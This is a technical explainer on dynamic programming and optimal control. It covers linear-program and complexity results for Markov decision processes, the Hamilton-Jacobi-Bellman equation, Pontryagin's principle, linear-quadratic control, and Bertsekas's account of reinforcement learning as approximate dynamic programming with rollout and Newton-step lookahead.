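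The paper mentions average cost as an alternative, but it can also favour the wrong behaviour. Suppose the robot returns to the start each time it reaches the goal and collects a bonus for arriving. One path takes 10 steps and costs 10 in total, a second takes 5 steps and costs 12, and a harmless loop away from the goal costs 0.3 per step. For a single trip, the first path is best. Under average cost, a bonus below 7 makes the loop best, and a bonus above 14 makes the second path best because it lets the robot collect bonuses twice as often. Only a bonus between 7 and 14 makes the robot take the first path, as the designer wanted. The paper derives the general form of this range, which in some problems is empty, so that no bonus works.

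### Solving the problem as a linear program

There is a third way to compute $V^*$, which Asadi and colleagues trace to d'Epenoux in 1963. Replace each maximum in the Bellman equation by a set of inequalities, one for every action:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \;\text{ for all } s, a$$

This is a *linear program*, which minimises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Any $V$ that satisfies the inequalities is at least as large as $TV$. Applying $T$ repeatedly can only lower it toward $V^*$, so $V^*$ is the smallest such $V$ in every state. The machine problem has two variables and three inequalities, and its solution is again 27.59 and 24.83. The optimal action in each state is the one whose inequality holds with equality.

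Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here the dual's variables are the discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Laurière, 2026) calls these occupation measures. Starting from a good machine, the optimal policy runs a good machine 6.90 discounted times and repairs a worn one 3.10 discounted times. The total is 10, as it must be when γ = 0.9, and 6.90 × 4 gives 27.6.

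### What an exact answer costs

Value iteration only approaches the true values, and the number of rounds it needs to find the best policy can depend on the exact sizes of the rewards. Suppose an owner can sell a factory today for 8.99 or lease it out for 1 a week forever, starting next week. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the lease is worth 9, so leasing is better. Starting from zero, value iteration selects the sale until the 65th round. If the offer is 8.9999, it takes 109 rounds, and each further 9 in the price adds about 22 more, even though the states, actions and discount factor stay the same. In 2014 Eugene Feinberg and Jefferson Huang used a similar example to prove that value iteration is not *strongly polynomial*. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations stays below some fixed polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, whatever the numerical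 data, and the numbers it handles do not become unmanageably long.

Policy iteration does better. Yinyu Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that it is strongly polynomial if γ is fixed. One can see why by counting the actions it discards. An action's loss is what the agent gives up by taking it once and acting optimally afterward. A policy's gap to the optimum is at least the largest loss among its actions, and at most that loss divided by 1 − γ, since the policy can incur the loss at every step. If the current gap is $D$, some action in use must therefore have a loss of at least $(1-\gamma)D$. After $k$ more rounds the gap is at most $\gamma^k D$. Once $\gamma^k$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$, the gap is smaller than that action's loss, so no later policy can contain the action. With γ = 0.9, every 22 rounds permanently eliminate at least one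 action, whatever the rewards are.

The same paper proves the result for the *simplex method*, the classic algorithm for linear programs, with the rule George Dantzig proposed. In a decision process, this rule changes the action only in the state with the largest improvement each round. Ye called the result surprising because the simplex method with this rule can take exponentially long on other linear programs.

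These bounds grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, list the bound on policy iteration's rounds as proportional to

$$\frac{A}{1-\gamma}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $A$ counts the available actions over all states. An earlier algorithm of Ye's, from 2005, depends on γ only through a logarithm, but takes a number of operations proportional to $A^4$. Graur and colleagues keep the mild dependence on γ and reduce the rest. Their method computes approximate values, uses them to find actions that cannot be optimal, deletes those actions and starts again. Testing a randomly chosen policy each time finds more of them on average, so the expected number of repetitions grows roughly with the number of states instead of the number of actions.

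Policy iteration can be slow when γ is very close to 1. In *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) built deterministic problems, with at most two actions per state, in which the successive policies follow the steps of a binary counter. By their formula, a 50-digit counter needs 5,909 states and more than 10¹⁵ rounds of policy iteration. The discount factor in that problem begins with more than 3,500 nines after the decimal point, which does not occur in practice. Their result for average reward is harder to dismiss because it involves no discount factor, though even there policy iteration is fast if the rewards are small whole numbers. Dantzig's rule is strongly polynomial on all these deterministic problems. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to coordination, because policy iteration changes the actions in many states at once,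 choosing each as if the others would stay the same.

Until November 2026, no one knew a strongly polynomial algorithm that solved discounted problems with random outcomes for every γ. Linear programming could solve them in polynomial time, but the known guarantees allowed the number of operations to grow with the number of digits in the data, as the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. On 20 October, Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026) described a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming as an open question in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*. The mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November.

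A decision process with $S$ states and $A$ actions in total becomes a linear program with $S$ variables and $A$ inequalities. The discount factor enters only as a multiplier of the transition probabilities, so it is part of the data, and the new bound on the number of operations does not depend on the data. A finite decision process with known rules therefore has a strongly polynomial exact solution for every γ below 1, however close to 1. The same holds for average reward, whose linear program has two variables per state.

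The new result concerns a different algorithm, so policy iteration still takes exponentially many rounds on Zhong and Ye's examples. The result also doesn't help with the curse of dimensionality. The factory with 50 different machines still has 2⁵⁰ states, and the linear program needs a variable for each. The argument also depends on the linear program being small. In *robust* decision processes, the agent knows the transition probabilities only within limits and prepares for the worst case. The size of the program constructed for these processes in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) can grow exponentially with the number of digits in γ, so a fast algorithm for linear programs does not make this approach fast.

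## What does optimal control theory add?

The factory owner acts once a week on a machine with two possible conditions, while a pilot acts continuously on an aircraft whose speed and height can take any value within a range. Control engineers needed a version of Bellman's equation for problems like the pilot's. They also found a family of such problems that they can solve exactly even when the state has many variables.

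### Letting the time step go to zero

In control engineering, $x$ is the state and $u$ the action. Suppose $x$ is a single number that changes at the rate $f(x,u)$, while cost builds up at the rate $c(x,u)$. Let $J(x,\tau)$ be the lowest total cost from $x$ with time τ left. During a short time $h$, the action $u$ costs about $c(x,u)h$ and moves the state to about $x + f(x,u)h$, so Bellman's equation becomes

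$$J(x,\tau+h) \approx \min_u \big[\, c(x,u)\,h + J(x+f(x,u)\,h,\ \tau) \,\big]$$

For small $h$, the last term is close to $J(x,\tau) + f(x,u)h\,\partial J/\partial x$. Subtracting $J(x,\tau)$ from both sides, dividing by $h$ and letting $h$ go to zero gives the *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation*:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \tau} = \min_u \Big[\, c(x,u) + f(x,u)\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x} \,\Big]$$

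The bracket adds the cost of acting now to the rate at which the action changes the cost still to come. Bellman derived the equation in 1954 for a maximisation problem and showed that it yields the Euler equation of the calculus of variations, the classical theory of curves that maximise or minimise an integral. Hamilton and Jacobi had used equations of this form in nineteenth-century mechanics. Bernhard and Deschamps (2017), in *Kalman on dynamics and control*, call continuous dynamic programming essentially a rediscovery of the work of the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory.

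For example, suppose the action is the speed, so that $dx/dt = u$, the cost rate is $x^2 + u^2$, and there is no deadline. Then $J$ does not depend on τ, and the left side is zero. The bracket $x^2 + u^2 + u\,dJ/dx$ is smallest at $u = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,dJ/dx$, and setting its minimum to zero gives $(dJ/dx)^2 = 4x^2$. Since costs are never negative, $J = x^2$, and the best action is $u = -x$.

There is a direct way to check this. Along any path $x^2$ changes at the rate $2xu$, so the cost rate equals $(x+u)^2$ minus the rate of change of $x^2$. Adding up over the whole path from $x_0$ gives

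$$\text{total cost} = x_0^2 - x_{\text{end}}^2 + \int (x+u)^2\,dt$$

Any control with a finite total cost must bring the state to zero, so its cost is at least $x_0^2$, and only $u=-x$ achieves exactly that. In his October 1960 lecture *The Theory of Optimal Control and the Calculus of Variations*, Rudolf Kalman used the same argument to show more generally that if a smooth function solves the equation and has the right values at the end, it gives the lowest cost, and taking the minimising action in each state is an optimal policy.

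The lowest cost is not always a smooth function of the state. For example, a robot is in a corridor that runs from −1 to 1. It can leave at either end, its speed is at most 1, and its cost is the time it takes to leave. The lowest cost from position $x$ is $1-|x|$, which has a kink at $x=0$, so the derivative in the equation does not exist there. Bellman's derivation assumed that all the derivatives it needed existed.

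### Pontryagin's maximum principle

In the spring of 1955, two Soviet Air Force colonels brought the topologist Lev Pontryagin a problem about aircraft manoeuvres, with five state variables and three controls. His collaborator Gamkrelidze recalls in *Discovery of the Maximum Principle in Optimal Control* (2003) that two of the controls had limits and entered the equations linearly, which ruled out the classical methods. Those methods look for a point where a derivative is zero, but the best setting of such a control usually lies at one of its limits. Pontryagin worked out the first version of his answer during "three consecutive sleepless nights", and a full proof of the final version took about a year.

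Pontryagin's method pairs each state variable with a second variable, the *costate* $p$, and combines them in a function called the *Hamiltonian*:

$$H(x,u,p) = c(x,u) + p\,f(x,u)$$

The *maximum principle* is that for every optimal control $u(t)$ there is a costate $p(t)$ such that

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}$$

and at each moment $u(t)$ minimises $H$ over the permitted actions. (In some degenerate problems the term $c$ drops out of $H$.) Pontryagin defined $H$ with the opposite sign, which is why he had a maximum. Kalman found a minimum more natural.

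The Hamiltonian is the bracket in the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, with $p$ in place of $\partial J/\partial x$. Where $J$ is smooth, the two are equal. To see this, set $p = \partial J/\partial x$ along an optimal path. It changes because the state moves and because the time left shrinks:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = f\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x^2} - \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x\,\partial \tau}$$

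Differentiating the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation with respect to $x$ gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x\,\partial \tau} = \frac{\partial c}{\partial x} + p\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + f\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x^2}$$

The best action also changes with $x$, but this adds nothing to the derivative because $H$ is already at its minimum. Kalman shows that the same holds when the best action is at a limit. Substituting the second line into the first leaves $dp/dt = -\partial H/\partial x$, which is Pontryagin's equation. The costate is therefore the increase in future cost per unit increase in $x$. In the example with $J = x^2$, it is $2x$. At $x=3$ it is 6, so moving the state to 3.01 raises the total cost by about 0.06.

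In the middle of the corridor there is no gradient, but either direction is optimal for the robot, and each route has its own constant costate, 1 for the left and −1 for the right. A slower route can also satisfy Pontryagin's principle, which is a weakness. From 0.5, going right takes 0.5 and going left takes 1.5, yet the leftward route meets all of the principle's conditions, with a costate of 1 throughout. The conditions are necessary for a path to be optimal, and *The Mathematical Theory of Optimal Processes* (Pontryagin, Boltyanskii and colleagues, 1962) presents them that way, but they do not compare the two exits as the function $1-|x|$ does.

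Kalman's example is an oscillator, such as a pendulum with small swings, that a limited force has to bring to rest as fast as possible. The best control always pushes at full force, one way or the other, and switches direction on a curve made of semicircles. The gradient of the minimum time becomes infinite on one side of the last arc of that curve, so the costate cannot equal the gradient everywhere, but the maximum principle still holds where the gradient is infinite.

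The two methods also require different amounts of computation. For the colonels' aircraft, a table of $J$ with 100 values for each of the five variables has 10¹⁰ entries. The maximum principle requires only ten ordinary differential equations, five for the state and five for the costate. The engineer usually knows the starting state and the conditions to meet at the end, so they must guess the initial costate and adjust it until the path meets those conditions. The result is a schedule of actions for one starting state, while $J$ gives the best action in every state.

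### The linear-quadratic problem

If the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic, an engineer can have the best action for every state without a table. The simplest case moves in discrete steps, with

$$x' = x + u, \qquad \text{cost per step } x^2 + u^2$$

where $x'$ is the next state. One can think of $x$ as a ship's distance from its proper course and $u$ as the correction. There is no discounting and no last step.

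Suppose the lowest total cost has the form $Kx^2$. Bellman's equation is then

$$Kx^2 = \min_u \big[\, x^2 + u^2 + K(x+u)^2 \,\big]$$

The derivative of the bracket with respect to $u$ is $2u + 2K(x+u)$, which is zero at

$$u = -\frac{K}{1+K}\,x$$

Putting this back in and dividing by $x^2$ gives the *Riccati equation* of the problem:

$$K = 1 + \frac{K}{1+K}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad K^2 - K - 1 = 0$$

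The positive solution is the golden ratio, $K = (1+\sqrt5)/2 \approx 1.618$. The best action is $u = -0.618x$, so each step leaves 38.2% of the deviation. From $x=1$ the total cost is 1.618, compared with 2 for correcting the whole deviation at once and 1.667 for correcting half of it each time.

$K = -0.618$ also satisfies Bellman's equation, but it would make the total cost negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The equation has only one solution when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded. Here there is no discounting and the costs have no upper limit, so one has to know which solution to take.

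Working backwards from a last step avoids the choice. With one step left, the best action is to do nothing, so $K_1 = 1$. The recursion $K_{n+1} = 1 + K_n/(1+K_n)$ then gives 3/2, 8/5 and 21/13, the last of which is already about 1.615. *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers* (McCausland, 1972) showed that these are ratios of successive Fibonacci numbers. The discrete problem becomes the continuous one as the steps get shorter. If each step has length $h$, so that $x' = x + hu$ and the cost per step is $h(x^2+u^2)$, the equation is $K^2 - hK - 1 = 0$. As $h$ goes to zero, $K$ falls to 1 and the best action becomes $u=-x$, as before.

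The weights in the cost determine how strongly the controller corrects deviations. If the cost per step is $x^2 + \rho u^2$, the equation becomes $K^2 - K - \rho = 0$ and the best action is $-x/K$. With ρ = 2 the controller corrects half the deviation at each step, and with ρ = 6 it corrects a third. Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010), in *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, treat such weights in general and call the resulting number a generalised golden ratio. Kalman asked the reverse question of which costs make a given rule optimal.

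With several variables, $x$ and $u$ are lists of numbers, the dynamics are $x' = Ax + Bu$, and the cost is $x^{\top}Mx + u^{\top}Nu$. The lowest cost is $x^{\top}Kx$, where the matrix $K$ solves

$$K = M + A^{\top}KA - A^{\top}KB\,(N + B^{\top}KB)^{-1}B^{\top}KA$$

and the best action is $u = -(N + B^{\top}KB)^{-1}B^{\top}KA\,x$. If every matrix is the number 1, this is the ship's equation again. For 50 state variables $K$ contains 1,275 different numbers, while a table with ten values per variable would need 10⁵⁰ entries. The linear-quadratic problem therefore escapes the curse of dimensionality, because the form of $J$ is known in advance. Bernhard and Deschamps report that the Apollo programme soon put Kalman's theory to use.

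### A fixed plan and a feedback policy

The captain of a ship that starts at $x=1$ can follow the policy $u=-0.618x$ or work out the corrections before leaving port: −0.618, −0.236, −0.090 and so on. Engineers call the policy *closed-loop* or feedback control, and the fixed plan *open-loop* control. If nothing disturbs the ship and the model is exact, the two produce the same actions and the same cost, because the captain can predict every later state from the first and learns nothing new by checking the position again.

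If wind and current add a random push $w$ at each step, with mean zero and variance σ², the pushes accumulate under the fixed plan. The variance of the deviation reaches 100σ² after 100 steps and keeps growing. No other fixed plan can reduce this variance, because none reacts to the pushes. Under the policy, the effect of each push shrinks to 38.2% of its size at the next step, and the average cost settles at 1.618σ² per step. Kalman gave the general reason, which is that a policy uses later states as well as the first.

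A planner can get much of this benefit by replanning at every step. *Model predictive control*, which is common in chemical plants, optimises over a limited number of future steps, applies the first action, discards the rest and repeats the calculation from the new state. Bertsekas (2024) points out in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* that the chess program AlphaZero chooses its moves in a very similar way, and he interprets such lookahead as a step of Newton's method.

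### Certainty equivalence

The best policy for the ship is the same with random pushes as without them. With a push $w$, the future cost in Bellman's equation averages

$$\mathbb{E}\big[K(x+u+w)^2\big] = K(x+u)^2 + K\sigma^2$$

The pushes add $K\sigma^2$ whatever the captain does, so the best correction is still $-0.618x$. This property is called *certainty equivalence*, which means the agent can act as if each uncertain quantity were certain to equal its expected value. The economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil found early versions in 1956 and 1957.

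It also holds if the captain has only noisy measurements of the position. The *Kalman filter* maintains an estimate $\hat{x}$ and corrects it after each measurement $y$:

$$\hat{x}' = \hat{x} + u + L\,(y - \hat{x})$$

If the pushes and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the best long-run $L$ is also 0.618, because the filter's error variance satisfies the same Riccati equation as the control problem. The best action is then $-0.618\hat{x}$. Engineers can design the filter and the controller separately. Bernhard and Deschamps note that Kalman anticipated this result in his 1960 papers but did not prove it, and that Joseph and Tou gave the first proof in 1961.

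Certainty equivalence depends on the linear dynamics, the quadratic cost and how the uncertainty enters. Suppose the rudder is unreliable, and a correction $u$ moves the ship by $bu$, where $b$ varies independently from step to step with mean 1 and variance 1. Larger corrections now bring larger errors. The equation becomes $K^2 - 2K - 1 = 0$, and the best action is $-0.414x$. A captain who replaced $b$ by its average would still use $-0.618x$, which is too large a correction.

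The best decision also depends on the shape of the cost function. A traveller's journey takes 20 or 40 minutes with equal probability, each minute early costs 1, and each minute late costs 10. Leaving 30 minutes ahead, to match the average journey time, has an expected cost of 55, while leaving 40 minutes ahead has an expected cost of 10.

If $b$ is fixed but unknown, a correction also helps to measure it. Steering well can then conflict with learning about the rudder, because a ship that stays on course reveals little about how it responds. Vernade and colleagues compare this conflict to the one between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning. They add that many adaptive controllers follow their targets well without identifying the whole system.

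### Stability and constraints

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the feedback policy and the value function from optimal control. They made less use of the costate $p$ because its equation contains the derivatives of $f$, which an agent without a model does not have. They also paid less attention to whether the system stays under control.

In the ship problem, the optimal controller also makes the system stable. The cost still to come, $1.618x^2$, falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step, so the deviation must die out. A function that decreases along every path like this is a *Lyapunov function*, the standard tool for proving stability. But optimality does not guarantee stability for every cost. In the unstable system $x' = 2x + u$, deviations double at each step if there is no control. With cost $x^2+u^2$, the best action is $-1.618x$, and each step shrinks the deviation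 to 38.2% of its previous size. If the cost is $u^2$ alone, doing nothing has zero cost, so the optimal controller lets the deviation keep doubling. Kalman's theorem excludes such cases with two conditions. The actions must be able to bring every state to the target (*controllability*), and every deviation must eventually affect the part of the cost that depends on the state (*observability*).

Discounting can remove the guarantee even when both conditions hold. For the same unstable system with cost $x^2+u^2$, the optimal policy stabilises the state only if γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.2, the optimal policy lets the deviation grow by 38% per step because the discounted cost of that growth is small. Practical discount factors are much closer to 1, but the threshold rises when the cost function puts more weight on actions. For $x' = 1.1x + u$ with cost $x^2 + 1000u^2$, the threshold is about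 0.90.

A controller that is optimal for its model can still become unstable when the real system differs slightly. Vernade and colleagues mention a 1978 paper by John Doyle, which showed that optimal controllers with a Kalman filter have no guaranteed tolerance for model error. Partly for this reason, control researchers usually expect a proof of stability or safety, whereas reinforcement learning researchers mostly judge a method by its performance on benchmarks.

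Physical limits on a controller's actions can also make some states impossible to recover from. Suppose the controller of $x' = 2x + u$ can only choose actions between −1 and 1. From $x = 1.1$, the best it can do is reach 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8, so the deviation keeps growing under any policy. The controller must therefore keep the deviation within 1, or within 0.8 if disturbances of up to 0.2 can occur. Bertsekas, who studied such safe regions in his 1971 doctoral thesis, calls them target tubes and notes that engineers ordinarily compute them before the controller starts running. A simpler alternative is to add a penalty to the cost for leaving the permitted states. But an agent that minimises total cost will break the limit whenever doing so reduces its other costs by more than the penalty, so the penalty must be larger than any such reduction.

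## How does Bertsekas derive reinforcement learning from dynamic programming?

Dimitri Bertsekas (1942–2026), a control theorist who taught at MIT for forty years, saw reinforcement learning as a collection of methods for dynamic programming problems that are too large to solve exactly. For example, an owner of 50 different machines may know every probability of wear but be unable to compute the best policy, because the value function has 2⁵⁰ entries. A reinforcement learning agent keeps Bellman's equation but approximates the value function. In *Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, Bertsekas (2025) wrote that reinforcement learning and dynamic programming deal with "exactly the same mathematical problem".

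Bertsekas came to this view from the most rigorous part of the subject. *Stochastic Optimal Control* (1978), which he wrote with his former student Steven Shreve, deals with a difficulty that the machine problem doesn't have. When states vary continuously, choosing the best action in each state can produce a value function so irregular that its average over the next state is undefined. Shreve recalls in MIT News' *Professor Emeritus Dimitri Bertsekas, influential computer scientist and prolific author, dies* that he had to learn a good deal of set theory before he could think about the question Bertsekas had given him.

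Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis then wrote *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996), which approximates the value function with a neural network or another trained function. The IEEE Control Systems Society's biography, *Dimitri P. Bertsekas*, credits him with reframing reinforcement learning as approximate dynamic programming. After moving to Arizona State University in 2019, he wrote several books connecting AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, with model predictive control.

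### One mapping for many problems

In *Abstract Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2022) argues that two properties of the Bellman operator $T$, monotonicity and contraction, determine most of the theory, and he calls the rest of a problem's structure "largely inconsequential". *Monotonicity* means that raising an estimate $V$ in some states never lowers $TV$ in any state. This is the condition from Furukawa and Iwamoto's work that a better tail never makes the whole worse. The proof that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution used only contraction, and the proof that policy iteration never makes a policy worse relied on monotonicity.

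Any other problem whose operator has both properties therefore gets the same results without new proofs. Suppose the factory owner wants to prepare for the worst case instead of the average one. The equation for a good machine becomes

$$V(\text{good}) = 4 + 0.9\,\min\{V(\text{good}),\, V(\text{worn})\}$$

and the equation for a worn machine stays the same. Raising either value cannot lower the minimum, and if two estimates differ by at most $d$ in every state, so do their minima. The operator is therefore monotone and a contraction. The only solution is 22 for a good machine and 20 for a worn one, and the best policy is never to repair. In the worst case a repaired machine wears out after a single week, so a repair is worth only 0.9 × 22 = 19.8.

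### A Bellman equation with too many solutions

Undiscounted problems often lack the contraction property. Bertsekas warns that the Bellman equation may then have several solutions, that value iteration may work from only some starting estimates, and that policy iteration may not work at all.

All three failures occur in a problem with one state and two actions. At each step, an agent can pay 1 to end a process or let it run for another step at no cost. There is no discounting, so the lowest possible cost is 0, which the agent achieves by never ending the process. The Bellman equation is

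$$J = \min\{1,\, J\}$$

and every number up to 1 solves it. Value iteration from 0 stays at 0, which is correct, but from 5 it moves to 1 and stays there. Policy iteration can fail too. If the agent starts with the policy of ending the process at once, waiting one step and then ending it also costs 1, so no action looks better and the method stops at a policy that is not optimal.

Either of two small changes to the problem removes the ambiguity. With a discount factor of 0.9, the only solution is 0. With a penalty of 0.01 for each step of waiting, the only solution is 1, and the best policy is to end the process at once. Shortest-route problems resemble the version with the penalty, because a driver who never arrives accumulates penalties forever. Bertsekas calls such models *semicontractive* because only some of their policies have a contraction-like property. Under suitable conditions,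 their theory is nearly as strong as that of discounted problems.

### Acting on an approximate value function

The central method in his account of reinforcement learning is *approximation in value space*. Let $\tilde J$ be an estimate of the lowest cost from each state. In state $x$, the agent takes the action that looks best if the estimate is right:

$$\tilde\mu(x) \in \arg\min_u \big[\, c(x,u) + \gamma\, \tilde J(f(x,u)) \,\big]$$

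Here $c$ is the cost of the step, $f$ gives the next state, and $\tilde\mu$ is the *one-step lookahead policy*. The agent makes this comparison only in states that arise, so it never fills in a table. If the owner of the 50 machines has one mechanic, who can repair one machine a week, there are at most 51 actions to compare. The next state is random, so the owner would estimate each average by simulating a sample of outcomes.

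An agent can also optimise over the next $\ell$ steps and apply the estimate $\tilde J$ after that. This gives the same action as applying the Bellman operator $\ell - 1$ times to $\tilde J$ and then looking one step ahead. For the machine with γ = 0.9 and an estimate of zero everywhere, looking three steps ahead is enough for the owner to choose repair, because the choice is the same as with three weeks left.

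The estimate can come from a trained neural network or from the exact solution of a simplified problem. In *rollout*, it is the cost of some existing policy, called the *base policy*. For example, a machine owner whose base policy is never to repair would simulate that policy starting with a good machine and with a worn one, and find that repairing now lowers the total cost. Rollout is one round of policy iteration, except that the agent computes only the values it needs for the current decision. If those values are exact, the rollout policy is therefore never worse than the base policy.

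Rollout can improve greatly on its base policy. In the ship problem, where $x' = x + u$ and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$, a captain who corrects 20% of the deviation at each step has a total cost of $2.89x^2$. Rollout from that policy corrects 74% at each step and lowers the total to $1.66x^2$, close to the optimum of $1.618x^2$. Because simulation takes time, the agent in *truncated rollout* simulates the base policy for a limited number of steps and estimates the remaining cost.

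### Why one step of lookahead is a step of Newton's method

Suppose the captain does not know the optimal coefficient 1.618 and guesses that the cost still to come is $\tilde K x^2$. One-step lookahead then gives the policy $u = Lx$ with $L = -\tilde K/(1+\tilde K)$. The captain follows this policy forever, so its real cost is $K_L x^2$, where

$$K_L = 1 + L^2 + (1+L)^2 K_L, \qquad\text{or}\qquad K_L = \frac{1+L^2}{1-(1+L)^2}$$

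With a guess of 1, the captain corrects half the deviation each time, at a cost of $1.667x^2$. Using 1.667 as the next guess lowers the cost to $1.6182x^2$. The optimal cost is $1.6180x^2$.

| Guess | Share of the deviation corrected | Real cost of the policy | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 0.049 |
| 1.667 | 0.625 | 1.6182 | 0.00015 |
| 1.6182 | 0.61806 | 1.6180 | 0.0000000014 |

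Value iteration from the same first guess gives 1.5 and then 1.6, which is 0.018 from the solution. Each iteration divides the error by about seven, while lookahead roughly squares the error once it is small. Squaring the error is typical of Newton's method, which replaces a curve with its tangent at the current guess and solves the resulting linear equation.

To see why the two agree, write the Riccati equation as $K = F(K)$ with $F(K) = 1 + K/(1+K)$. If the captain uses $u = Lx$ once and the cost afterward is $Kx^2$, the total coefficient is

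$$F_L(K) = 1 + L^2 + (1+L)^2 K$$

For each $L$, $F_L(K)$ is a straight line in $K$. $F(K)$ is the minimum of $F_L(K)$ over all $L$, so the curve $F$ never rises above any of the lines. Lookahead from $\tilde K$ selects the $L$ that attains the minimum there, so its line touches the curve at $\tilde K$ without crossing it and is therefore the tangent. Newton's next guess is the solution of $K = F_L(K)$, which is also the equation for the real cost of the policy $u = Lx$. For $\tilde K = 1$, the tangent is $1.25 + 0.25K$, and the next guess is 1.667.

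The captain only has to choose $L$ by lookahead and never has to carry out Newton's method. The Newton step is the change from the guessed cost to the cost the ship actually incurs.

The argument extends to other problems, because a fixed policy always gives a linear equation and the Bellman operator takes the best of these in each state. With finitely many actions, the operator has corners where two actions tie, so it has no single tangent there. *Control and Reinforcement Learning through the Lens of Optimization* (Ok, Sharifi Kolarijani and colleagues, 2025) describes policy iteration as a version of Newton's method for such functions, with quadratic convergence near the solution. It also cautions that two algorithms with similar update rules need not have the same guarantees, and that the pure Newton method can diverge on ordinary optimisation problems. Bertsekas (2022), in *Newton's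 method for reinforcement learning and model predictive control*, calls fast convergence in the general case a plausible result that "likely holds under appropriate conditions", and writes that several of his suggested results still need rigorous proof.

### How good the estimate has to be

If the captain guesses that the future cost is zero, one-step lookahead gives $L = 0$, so the ship never corrects its course and the cost is infinite. The tangent at 0 is $1 + K$, which is parallel to the line $K$, so the Newton step has no solution. Two-step lookahead avoids this because the extra step turns the guess of 0 into $F(0) = 1$, and the resulting policy costs $1.667x^2$ as before.

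In the unstable system $x' = 2x + u$, with the same costs, even some positive guesses fail. A guess of 0.5 gives a correction of only $-0.67x$, so the deviation grows by a third at each step. The equation for this policy's cost still has a solution, −1.86, but Bertsekas points out that it is meaningless because the true cost is infinite. Any guess above 1 gives a stable policy, and two-step lookahead raises the guess of 0.5 to 2.33. The resulting policy costs $4.63x^2$, against an optimum of $4.24x^2$. Overestimates do much less harm. In the original ship problem, with a guess of 100, more than sixty times too high, the captain corrects almost the whole deviation at once, which costs $1.98x^2$.

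When there are only a few actions, the loss can jump. The lookahead owner with γ = 0.9 repairs a worn machine if the estimates for good and worn differ by more than 2.22. The true difference is 2.76, so if both estimates are within 0.26 of the truth, the policy is exactly optimal. But if the estimate for a good machine is 0.3 too low and the one for a worn machine 0.3 too high, the owner never repairs, and loses 4.83 from a worn machine. The general bound from the third section, 2γε/(1 − γ), allows a loss of 5.4 here. It therefore comes close to the actual loss in one case and is far too pessimistic in the other. With $\ell$-step lookahead the bound becomes

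$$\frac{2\gamma^{\ell}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Two steps only reduce it to 4.86, but in this example the owner then repairs and loses nothing.

Bertsekas describes two remedies for an estimate that is too inaccurate. One is a more powerful neural network, since more data will not help if the network cannot represent a good enough estimate. The other is longer lookahead or rollout. For a finite problem with discounting, a sufficiently long lookahead gives an optimal policy however bad the estimate is, but the required length may be impractical. In *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, Bertsekas admits that no method is guaranteed to work for all or even most problems.

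Bertsekas offers a way to reduce the computation that long lookahead requires. Only the first step acts as the Newton step, while the later ones improve its starting point, so the agent should optimise the first step exactly and can simplify the rest. In the example of the ship with the unreliable rudder, if the captain replaces the rudder's random effect with its average at every step, the cost is $2.93x^2$. If the captain allows for the randomness in the first step and uses the average only after that, the correction is $-0.382x$ and the cost falls to $2.43x^2$, compared with an optimum of $2.41x^2$.

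### AlphaZero, TD-Gammon and model predictive control

Bertsekas divides all these systems into *off-line training*, which produces the estimate before the system is used, and *on-line play*, which chooses each action by lookahead. AlphaZero's training is an approximate form of policy iteration. It plays against itself, and the results train one network output to evaluate positions. It also searches from many positions to find moves better than its current choices, and these train a second output to propose moves. Training then continues with the improved player.

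During a game, AlphaZero searches a selective tree of moves and replies, evaluates the positions at the end of the tree with its network, and plays the move that comes out best. According to Bertsekas, the full program plays much better than any human, but it would not play well enough to beat strong human opponents if it simply played the move its network proposes.

Gerald Tesauro's 1990s backgammon program, TD-Gammon, has the same two parts but a shorter lookahead. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, and the dice multiply the possible continuations so quickly that the program looks only one or two steps ahead. The 1996 version added truncated rollout. It simulated many games from the current position, stopped each after a number of moves, evaluated the resulting position with the network and averaged the results. The term "rollout" comes from rolling the dice in these simulated games.

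In model predictive control, the estimate is the cost that engineers assign to the state at the end of the planning period. This estimate can be crude, and the Newton argument helps explain why the method still works. The argument is also relevant to stability, which concerns engineers. If they use the cost of a stable base policy as the estimate, the lookahead policy is stable too.

### Does lookahead matter more than training?

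Bertsekas concludes from these examples that how well a system plays depends mainly on the Newton step it performs on-line, "while off-line training plays a secondary role by comparison".

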